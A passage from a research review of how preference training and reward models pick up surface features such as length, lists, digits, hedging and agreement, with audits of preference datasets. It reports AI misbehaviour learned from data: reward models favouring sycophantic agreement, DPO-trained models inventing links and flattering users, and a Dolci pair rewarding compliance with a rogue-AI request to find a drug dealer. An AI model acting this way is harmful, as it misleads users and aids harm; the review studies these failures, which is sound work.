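| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The clearest support comes from mathematics, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97% to near chance on a second dataset, while the separate reward model's accuracy did not fall. Razin and colleagues treat the switch to the second dataset as a change in wording, but its pairs may differ in other ways too.

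The chat results are less clear. Rewording and translation lowered the separate reward model's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, although the implicit reward was still less accurate on the new wordings. Razin and colleagues point out that held-out pairs also differ from the training pairs in wording, so most of the implicit reward's loss in accuracy may already have occurred on those pairs. This explanation is consistent with their theory, though the low score on held-out pairs could have other causes. The implicit reward was also about 10 points better when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, which reliance on particular tokens does not explain.

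A model can evidently learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, so the implicit reward's weakness probably doesn't arise because DPO must learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more often than the separate reward model, even though the language model behind it could not produce a single correct route.

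None of these experiments planted a spurious feature, so they don't show that DPO picks up surface features more readily than a reward model does. DPO's mechanism makes this plausible for some features. Digits and the asterisks that mark bold type are a small set of tokens that recur across many subjects, so training that raises their probability in one answer could easily raise it in others. This argument applies less directly to length, which has no token of its own. Separate reward models are also susceptible, since Zhang and colleagues biased theirs with a few hundred pairs.

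### Planted dates

Dates are the closest documented case to digit density in preference training. Shuieh and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted irrelevant features such as dates and particular words in either 10% or 90% of the preferred answers. They trained 162 Llama models of three sizes, each with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked as good or bad.

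One of the three tasks was answering questions about a passage. The researchers describe a dataset in which 90% of the correct answers contain a random date, such as 1947, and the incorrect answers contain none. The rule "pick the answer with a date" would then have a feature accuracy of 95%. If 10% of the correct answers contained dates, the rule's feature accuracy would be 55%.

The other two tasks were mathematical reasoning and following instructions with set constraints. Results varied by task:

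- In mathematics, DPO and KTO were relatively robust to the planted features.
- In tasks that depended heavily on context, supervised fine-tuning held up better.
- Across all tasks, more contamination often lowered accuracy, but in some cases it did no harm.

Shuieh and colleagues measured whether answers were correct, but not how often they contained the planted date or word, so the mixed results don't show that the models ignored these features. A model that added "in 1947" to every answer could still get full marks if the rest was right. Accuracy could also fall without the model inserting more dates, for example because it learned less about the passage from pairs it could rank by date alone.

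The comparison also lacks a group trained without planted features. If dates never appear in the rejected answers, even the 10% condition has a far larger share of planted pairs than Zhang and colleagues needed to bias their reward models. Models in both conditions may have learned the feature, and if they did, similar accuracy at 10% and 90% would be little evidence that they resist it. Counting the dates in answers from models trained with 0%, 10% and 90% contamination would show whether they learned it.

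The outcome of supervised fine-tuning is easier to guess. If 90% of the answers a model learns to imitate contain a date, the model will probably write dates very often, though this would be imitation rather than a learned preference for dates.

The published example of a date pair raises a further doubt, because its question asks for a date. A good answer would include one, so a model that does so may be responding to the question. Whether the feature is spurious depends on the prompt, as it does with numbers in a financial summary.

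### Has anyone tested digits?

No published experiment appears to have planted digit density in preference pairs and then counted the digits in the model's output. The nearest test of numbers in general is in a post called *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which describes a project carried out partly by an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The project tested which of two features classifiers (models that sort texts into two groups) learn when both predict the label perfectly.

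One of its 37 features is "numerical density", which is whether a passage contains many exact numbers, percentages or dates, or uses only vague words like "many" and "several". Another is whether it mentions specific dates or times. To set numerical density against emotional tone, for example, the researchers would train a model to separate emotional passages full of numbers from neutral passages without any, then test it on neutral passages with numbers and emotional ones without, where the two features point to different labels.

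The researchers ran 1,326 such contests on Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model. They gave each feature a strength, similar to a chess player's rating, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which feature the model will follow. For fine-tuned models, strengths estimated from the other contests predicted the winner 92.4% of the time. The post plots the strengths, but its text doesn't state the strength of numerical density.

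Features closer to quality, such as lying, harmfulness and sycophancy, were among the weakest of the 37. In one contest, the training data paired emotional language with false statements and emotionless language with true ones. The fine-tuned model sorted new passages by tone, even when every sentence in an emotionless passage was false. A model may learn a surface feature in place of accuracy when the two always coincide in the training data. Preference data usually contains some pairs that separate them, so these contests are a harsher test than ordinary training.

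"Leetspeak", one of the strongest features, changes digit density far more than "numerical density" does. It replaces the letters a, e, i, o and s with 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5, which turns roughly a third of the characters in ordinary English text into digits. But it also misspells nearly every word, so a model could recognize it without responding to the digits. Numerical density is confounded too, because it adds exact information as well as digits. To isolate the effect of digits, an experiment would need to keep the numbers the same and vary only whether they appear as "11" or "eleven", while controlling for length.

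In follow-up tests, the researchers trained a reward model on preferences in which quality and style went together. The style features that had won as labels also tended to influence the reward model most. When two features differed clearly in strength, the same one generally won under DPO as under supervised fine-tuning. These tests used an earlier set of 21 features, which the post doesn't list, so the set may not have included numerical density. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the post's conclusions is wrong, and puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

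## Which surface features do reward models trained on real data reward?

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gained in early preference training came from longer answers. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), the same study found that the chosen response was longer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets, and that reward models learned a strong link between length and score from this mild imbalance. Researchers have since found that reward models also respond to lists, jargon, hedging and the habits of particular language models, and that some newer reward models penalize length.

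### Correlations and counterfactual pairs

The easiest test is to score many responses with a reward model and calculate how strongly a feature correlates with the score. But the feature may correlate with the score only because it accompanies something that should be rewarded. If correct answers in the sample contain more digits, a reward model that scores responses only on correctness will still give higher scores, on average, to responses with more digits.

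A counterfactual test compares a reward model's scores for two versions of a response that are meant to differ only in the feature. This is the intervention from the first section. If the score changes, the cause must be the feature or something else that the edit changed.

Edits meant to change one surface feature often change something else too. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model lengthens a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words. In another example, a sentence becomes a list with three numbered points, which raises its digit density from zero to about 3%, so a reward model that rewards digits would appear to reward lists.

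The rewriting model can also leave its own habits in the text. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore use a method called RATE, which rewrites each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so habits that appear in both should largely cancel. This doesn't help with content that the rewriter adds and removes along with the feature, such as the advice about 30 minutes.

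### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they made 100 pairs and had three people judge each one. They compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on a widely used collection of preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of reward models.

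The reward models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. Yet they disagreed with people least about lists, in about 15% of pairs, because people preferred lists about as much as the models did. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

As with the planted formats, these percentages don't show how strong a preference is. If people don't care about a feature, their majority vote will favor each version about equally often, so a reward model that always picks the same version will disagree with them about half the time.

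To see whether the preferences could have come from the training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one response was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may amplify small imbalances in the data.

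The amplification may partly come from the test itself. Suppose jargon adds 0.2 points to a response's score, while other differences between two responses typically amount to 2 points. The response with jargon will win about 54% of ordinary pairs, much as in the training data, but it will win every pair that differs only in jargon. A reward model can therefore match the training labels and still show an extreme preference for jargon in a counterfactual test.

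The opposite signs of the two correlations are harder to explain this way, since people and reward models judged the same rewritten pairs. One possible reason is that the rewriting made the features unusually noticeable, which Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest affected their human judges.

### Newer reward models can penalize length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models for several biases. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which share a training method but start from different language models. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

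For the length test, Fein and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B solve each GSM8K problem up to 100 times. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution, then asked Llama to rewrite the correct one at two to three times the length. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the short and long correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

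The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution. The last two columns give the results after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Short correct | Long correct | Short, corrected | Long, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
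| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picked the correct solution when it was much longer. By contrast, lengthening a correct solution made the four newer models more likely to prefer a wrong one, by 25 percentage points for the Allen Institute's model. Fein and colleagues point out that developers trained these newer models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and argue that such efforts can overcorrect.

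Another possible explanation is that the small model introduced mistakes when it tripled the length of the solutions, and a reward model would be right to penalize those mistakes. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions, but not the longer versions.

Padding also lowers digit density. If a solution has 60 digits in 900 characters and a padded version has the same 60 digits in 2,500 characters, digit density falls from 6.7% to 2.4%. A reward model that scored solutions with higher digit density higher would then seem to penalize length.

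In a correlation test, however, the same five models all tended to give longer responses higher scores on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. The correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. These figures combine responses to different prompts, and some of the longer responses may deserve their higher scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same open-ended prompt, the average correlations were only between −0.06 and +0.17. The Skywork model built on Llama slightly favoured longer answers there (+0.13) but penalized padded solutions in mathematics, so the effect of length on its scores depends on the task and on what the extra words contain.

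### Hedging, answer order and agreement

Reward models also penalize expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers on four sets of questions. On average, this made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely to prefer the correct answers to wrong answers that were stated directly.

They also compared the same wrong answer with and without hedging. The hedged version is less likely to mislead a reader, so it should score higher. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the Skywork model built on Llama preferred the hedged version only 0.7% of the time. In one exception, the Allen Institute's model preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time on a set of factual questions.

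Reward models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depended on the order of the options. On the mathematics questions, accuracy varied as the correct option moved among the four positions, with a standard deviation of 8 to 28 points depending on the reward model. The DeBERTa model favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The order of the options is part of the prompt, but a language model trained with such a reward model could learn the same preference.

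Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy using only questions whose answers each reward model ranked correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models preferred the agreeing response in 24% to 63% of cases.

### How much a simple correction helps

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining. They edited the hidden representation, h, from which a reward model computes its score. To find the part related to length, they averaged h over long correct solutions, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then replaced h with

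h − (p · h) p

This removes the part of h that lies along p, so the score can no longer depend on it.

As the table above shows, the correction removed most of the length gap in three of the newer models, including the Allen Institute's, where it shrank from 25 to 6 points. In the Skywork model built on Llama, the gap shrank only from 7.5 to 5.5 points. The DeBERTa model ended up slightly below chance on both kinds of solution, since removing its shortcut did not make it better at mathematics.

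These results don't show whether length itself caused the gap, because the direction p captures everything the rewriting changed on average, which may include extra mistakes or fewer digits per character.

A similar correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging, which had averaged 22.6 points. When Fein and colleagues combined the corrections for length, hedging, answer order and stated confidence, overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They report no significant loss, but their test only rules out a drop of five points or more, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark.

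The length correction made little difference to which answers the newer models selected. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by 0.2 points or less. Those four models' scores barely correlated with length among these solutions even before the correction, so a bias that appears with padded text may seldom affect a choice between ordinary answers.

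The method failed for sycophancy. On mathematics questions, it made the Allen Institute's model agree with wrong suggestions 89% of the time instead of 76%, and accept helpful ones 28% of the time instead of 96%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too closely tied to useful information for a single direction to separate them.

### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether style can outweigh correctness. It contains prompts about general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety, each with a good and a bad response. GPT-4o wrote most of both the good and the bad responses, so a reward model can't succeed by recognizing which response came from a stronger model. Each response comes in three versions: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and other formatting.

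Pairing each of three good versions with each of three bad ones gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three groups. In Easy pairs, the good response is more detailed or more heavily formatted. In Normal pairs, the two responses have the same style. In Hard pairs, the bad response is more detailed or more heavily formatted.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66, so the extra words raised the score by more than the error lowered it.

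The table shows the accuracy of several reward models, where guessing would give 50%. The results for the second generation come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first generation, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% |
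| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

The first-generation model had the best average score in 2024, but it did worse than guessing on Hard pairs, with an accuracy of 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. The largest V2 model in the table reaches 70.1% on Hard pairs, 22 points below its accuracy on Easy pairs.

As the V2 models get larger, Hard accuracy rises by 15 points while Easy accuracy hardly changes. This fits the earlier prediction that models rely less on surface features as they get better at judging quality. But a higher Hard score can also come from a weaker or reversed preference for style. SOLAR 10.7B, a chat model that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 69.4% on Hard pairs and 57.5% on Easy ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing corrections consistently raised Hard scores while lowering Easy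 ones.

The gap between Easy and Hard also overstates the effect of style. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarizing the detailed ones, and in the general-knowledge category this cut correct responses from an average of 351 tokens to 40. A summary that short must leave out a lot of information that some readers would want. The Hard pairs that differ only in formatting are a cleaner test of style.

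Liu and colleagues also checked whether these scores predict the behavior of language models trained with the reward models. They trained language models with PPO, using four reward models that had each been trained on a different dataset. The reward models with higher Hard accuracy produced language models whose results depended less on length and formatting. With only four reward models, the evidence is suggestive at best.

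In another comparison on the same four datasets, DPO's implicit reward always had a higher average accuracy on RM-Bench than a separate reward model, by 2 to 5 points. So although Razin and colleagues found that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording, it isn't always less accurate.

### Do reward models recognize who wrote a response?

If a classifier can identify the model behind a text, a reward model may also be able to. Fein and colleagues looked for signs of this in 4,800 responses. For each of ten language models, they measured how predictable each response was to that model relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the reward.

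The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text that was typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. They didn't simply favour text typical of the language model they were built on, since scores from the Skywork model based on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with how typical the text was of Qwen3 8B. Because the test only measures correlation, text typical of Qwen2.5 7B may simply have been better.

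In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what reward models learn from PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets described earlier. For each dataset, they trained the same kind of reward model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other 5. They kept each person's pairs together, so a reward model tested on a person's pairs had never trained on that person's other choices.

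For each pair, Verhoeven and colleagues compared the average probability of a correct ranking with and without the pair in the training data. They call the difference counterfactual memorization. If the probability is 90% for models that trained on the pair and 40% for models that did not, the difference is 50 percentage points. In this example, the general rules that reward models learned from other pairs favor the wrong response, so the models that trained on the pair had to memorize the answer.

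Verhoeven and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict these results from 84 features of the responses, such as length and politeness, along with information about the raters and the models that wrote them. For PRISM, its predictions of memorization depended most on which of the 21 language models wrote each response. This contributed 0.45 on average, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the rater preferred one response and 0.20 for length and complexity.

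The reward models' input didn't include the names of the language models, so they had to rely on the text. Their average scores for the 21 language models closely followed the raters' scores. On unseen pairs, the reward models did much worse when the rater had rejected a response from a language model that people usually liked. They did better on such pairs after training on them, which suggests that they had learned which language models' responses tend to win and memorized the exceptions.

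Reward models might favour popular models' answers without recognizing who wrote them. Popular models presumably write better answers on average, so a reward model that judged quality imperfectly would also favour them, and would make mistakes when their answers were worse. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations.

In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the responses, and information about the rater mattered more. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment meant to add less educated participants. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics discussed, and suggest that the reward models memorized something about this group. The group's preferences may also just have been harder to predict. Either way, the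 finding is about a recruitment wave and doesn't show that reward models can recognize individual raters.

As with the writer's identity, how well the reward models did on unseen pairs varied with length. They did better when the chosen response was longer or more complex than the rejected one, and worse when it was shorter. In PRISM, the pairs the models had to memorize typically had brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word.

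Despite these shortcuts, the reward models correctly ranked 63% of unseen pairs from new people in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Accuracy had peaked at 65% and 72% after one pass through the data, but Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained the models for longer. A reduced version of the experiment with a 3B model gave similar results.

### Where the biases come from

A counterfactual test can show that a reward model favours lists, but not why. The preference could come from the pairs, the language model the developer started with, or the way training combined the two.

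The starting model affects some biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ systematically in the values they favour, even when the source and amount of preference data are the same. Formatting preferences may also carry over from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues' reward model slightly preferred bold type even though they had removed all bold type from its preference data.

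In Fein and colleagues' length test, both the starting model and the later training seemed to affect how much padding lowered a reward model's accuracy. Two of the reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points in Skywork's and by 25 points in the Allen Institute's. The three Skywork models share a training method, yet their accuracy fell by between 7.5 and 13.9 points.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs and got 87.6% accuracy on Easy pairs and 42.4% on Hard pairs in RM-Bench. They then trained again from the same starting model, changing only the weight of each pair, with weights designed to reduce the preference for style. Easy accuracy fell to 73.6% and Hard accuracy rose to 56.6%, while Normal accuracy changed by only 1.5 points.

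This shows that the pairs influence the bias, but they may not have created it, because suitable weights could also counteract a preference Gemma already had. Wang and colleagues also used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of style. To measure how much a particular feature of the pairs contributes, researchers would need to train the same starting model on versions of the dataset that differ only in that feature.

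## Can a spurious difference be found before training, and does it predict what the model learns?

Developers can check a preference dataset for surface differences before they train on it, because the check needs only the responses and their labels. The simplest audit measures how many labels a program can predict from surface features alone:

1. Compute surface features for every response, such as length, digit density and the number of bold phrases.
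2. Put the two responses in each pair in random order, and subtract the second one's features from the first one's.
3. Fit a logistic regression that uses only these differences to predict whether the first response is the chosen one.
4. Test it on pairs whose prompts were not used to fit it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each type of prompt.

The result is a reward model restricted to surface features. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and with 5,000 test pairs, chance typically shifts accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, so 55% is clear evidence of a surface difference. The last step detects rules that cancel out across the dataset, such as when chosen responses have more digits in mathematics and fewer in essays.

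An overall score can also hide a rare feature. Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model by planting bold type in a few hundred pairs, too few to change the audit's overall accuracy much. The audit should therefore also report how often the two responses in a pair differ in each feature and, among those pairs, how often the response with more of the feature is preferred. For the planted bold type, the second figure would be 100%.

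### What a high score means

A high score shows that surface features predict the labels, but they may do so because they correlate with quality. In the earlier example of raters who cared only about quality, better responses also tended to have more digits. A classifier given only digit density would learn a weight of 0.1 for it, while a model that could also measure quality would learn a weight of zero.

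A developer can separate the two cases by repeating the audit on pairs that are equally good by some independent measure. In mathematics, for example, they could keep only the pairs in which both final answers are correct. If digit density still predicts the label, the correctness of the final answer can't be the reason, although the quality of the explanation might be.

A low score is also limited evidence, because it covers only the listed features. Curci and colleagues could tell two generators' responses apart with 11 style features, but they chose those features by looking at the answers to one kind of problem.

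### Searching for features automatically

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to propose the features. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without their labels and writes each surface pattern it suggests as a line of code that returns true or false, for example by testing whether a response has more than 300 words. A second model checks that the code matches the pattern's description, and the method discards near-duplicates.

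The program then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, using an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The program keeps a pattern only if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant after a correction for the number of patterns tested. The pattern must pass this test in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

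Ravuru and Srivastava ran this search separately on each of RewardBench 2's six subsets. The table shows some of the patterns that survived.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated label | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than five digits | Rejected | 3.44 |
| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Safety | More than five digits | Rejected | 1.69 |
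| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 2.83 |

The digit counts are the closest match to the running example in real preference data. In the Focus subset, 80% of responses with more than five digits were rejected. Together with the odds ratio, this implies that about 54% of responses with five or fewer digits were rejected. In the Safety subset, the figures are 81% and about 72%. But the counts aren't adjusted for length, and longer responses usually contain more digits. Long responses also tended to lose in the Focus subset, so digit counts may add nothing to what length already predicts.

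Some of the other patterns are clearly signs of quality. The highest odds ratio, 161, is for refusal phrases in answers to prompts about personal information, where refusing is often correct. In the Ties subset, naming a Hogwarts house from the Harry Potter books was associated with the chosen label. Ravuru and Srivastava call this annotation noise, but it is more likely because one of the questions asks for a house. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, so either the subset has no surface differences or it has some that the proposed patterns can't express.

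RewardBench 2 is a test set, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not check whether any reward model uses these patterns. They did check ordinary text classifiers, by having GPT-4o edit texts to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, then measuring how much the classifier's prediction changed.

In film reviews, words like "superb" and "terrible" had average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because reviewers use such words to express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. The remaining words in the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion.

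In another task, the classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns, the one with the highest odds ratio (10.0) was the only one that neither classifier seemed to use. The test of that pattern had only 27 edited examples, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the largest measured effect, 15 points, came from a pattern with an odds ratio of only 3.5. BERT also used three patterns that RoBERTa did not use, although both classifiers had trained on the same data. What a model learns therefore depends partly on the model, which an audit of the data alone can't take into account.

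### Comparing wanted and unwanted differences

The methods so far don't weigh the surface differences in a pair against its difference in quality. *DCRM* introduces a measure that does something similar, the distance-calibrated reward margin. For each pair, it is

DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − ½) / (edit distance + probability gap + 1)

The reward margin comes from an existing reward model and stands for the wanted difference. The edit distance is the number of tokens you would insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The probability gap is the difference between the log probabilities the starting model gives to the two responses. Together, the edit distance and the probability gap stand for all the differences in the pair, so a high DCRM means that much of the difference is wanted.

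The researchers built several kinds of pairs and trained small chat models on them with DPO. The table shows three of the results for Llama 3.2 1B. Before this training, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 14.2% against a GPT-4 model.

| Source of the pairs | Average DCRM (scaled) | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama wrote both responses, a reward model ranked them | 7.53 | 22.8% |
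| Two other models wrote one each, a reward model ranked them | 1.17 | 20.0% |
| Same responses, with the stronger model's always chosen | 0.44 | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same responses, so only the labels explain the drop in the win rate. In the pairs where the stronger model always won, the chosen responses contained more emojis, and the trained model's answers also contained more emojis.

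Across all the trained models, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. The probability gap alone had an almost equally strong correlation, at −0.55. Models trained on high-DCRM pairs selected from a larger pool of responses improved further.

DCRM estimates how useful a pair is, but it doesn't identify which features the model will learn. It is also affected by the reward model's biases. If two answers are identical except that one has "11" and the other "eleven", the distance between them is tiny, so a reward model with a slight preference for digits would give the pair a very high DCRM, even though a model trained on that pair could learn only to prefer digits.

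### Looking at the pairs through the model

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to predict what a particular model will learn by running the pairs through it before preference training. The study comes from Goodfire, a company building the method into Silico, a commercial tool.

Bhalla and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 8B, which they had trained to follow instructions but not yet on preference pairs. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used, on the model's internal activity. The autoencoder represents the activity at each token with a small number of features, out of about 65,000. Because a single concept is often spread over many features, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters.

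The pairs came from Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs. For each pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if it passes the threshold in both responses or neither. The average over a cluster, between −1 and 1, shows which response expresses the concept more.

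Bhalla and colleagues also sorted the pairs into 512 groups by topic, ignoring which response was chosen. For each topic and each feature cluster, they calculated

contrast = average score within the topic − average score in all other topics

If the refusal cluster averages −0.30 in pairs about weapons and −0.05 elsewhere, the contrast is −0.25, which means the labels favour refusal less for weapons than elsewhere. To exclude chance findings, a contrast was kept only if it had the same sign in both halves of the data.

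The subtraction removes effects that run through the whole dataset. For example, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features will pass the threshold more often in those responses. But the subtraction would also remove a spurious feature that affects all topics equally. If numerals averaged +0.2 in every topic, every contrast would be zero, while the simple audit would detect the difference.

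A second version of the method selects the prompts that most strongly express a concept, then looks for features that the labels favour or disfavour more strongly for those prompts than in the rest of the data.

### How well the predictions held up

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They had it answer Dolci prompts before and after training and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The predictions from response features accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). Those for combinations of a prompt type and a response feature accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58). They expected the lower figure because many prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data.

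An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy because the prompts came from the training data and the same features were used for both prediction and measurement. DPO is designed to make responses like the chosen ones more likely, so features more common in chosen responses should usually become more common in the model's responses. The result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

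Many of the strongest differences in the broad view also concern formatting, standard refusals and assistant-like tone, which simpler methods can often detect. Predicting the same changes from counts of words and formatting marks would show how much the internal features add.

### What Dolci taught

The most serious finding was that in some Dolci pairs, the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plain-language summary of the research, describes a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, where the user asks the model to play a rogue AI and find a dealer who can supply a certain substance. The chosen response complies.

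After DPO, Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so they seem to have become less inclined to refuse in general. The largest had trained on Tülu 3 data instead of Dolci.

The prompt-based version turned up four narrower behaviours, all of which increased after DPO:

- adding links to answers on sensitive topics
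- praising users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics
- writing a peculiar kind of fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish
- naming the benchmark that a question came from

The links are the clearest example of a surface feature being learned in place of quality. A link to a good source makes an answer more useful, but a program can count links without checking where they lead. After DPO, the model added many more links to its answers on sensitive topics, and when Bhalla and colleagues inspected them, they found that almost all were made up.

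The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026), which built Dolci, confirms in its own account that Goodfire traced part of the loss of safety to individual pairs. It stresses that the method found the fan fiction without anyone first defining it as a risk. But Ai2 did not repeat the experiments, and it also uses the account to promote its policy of publishing training data and intermediate models.

### Blocking a feature during training

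If an audit finds an unwanted feature, developers can try to keep the model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four approaches:

- **Filtering** removes pairs or individual tokens that express the feature.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the feature during training, and leaves it out afterwards.
- **Activation steering** adds the feature to the model's internal activity during training, so the model has less reason to learn it.
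- **Reward shaping** corrects the reward for how strongly each response expresses the feature.

For DPO, the idea behind reward shaping can be written as

loss = −log σ(reward margin + λ × feature margin)

The feature margin is how much more strongly the chosen response expresses the feature than the rejected one, and λ sets the correction's strength. Without the added term, a pair's influence on training starts at 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. If the added term is 1, the influence falls to 0.27, because the feature already accounts for much of the preference. If the term is −1, because the rejected response expresses the feature more, the influence rises to 0.73.

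Bhalla and colleagues first tested these approaches on traits they had planted in the data, such as cheerfulness, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. For 5% of the Dolci prompts, they replaced the pair with a new one in which only the chosen response had the trait. The model trained on the goblin pairs mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions. All four approaches could reduce the planted traits substantially, although removing tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

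Bhalla and colleagues had also added each planted trait to 5% of the earlier instruction data, so the results for these traits don't show how much preference pairs can teach by themselves. The researchers also weren't searching for an unknown trait. In the paper's experiments, they knew each trait and used separate examples of it to locate it inside the model, although Goodfire writes in its summary that the method identified the goblins.

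The approaches were less precise on traits the model had learned from Dolci itself. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold type, the model usually also produced fewer emojis, tables or dashes. Methods that used features from the sparse autoencoder had fewer side effects but also reduced formatting less. Token removal and reward shaping worked best overall and generally preserved the model's benchmark scores.

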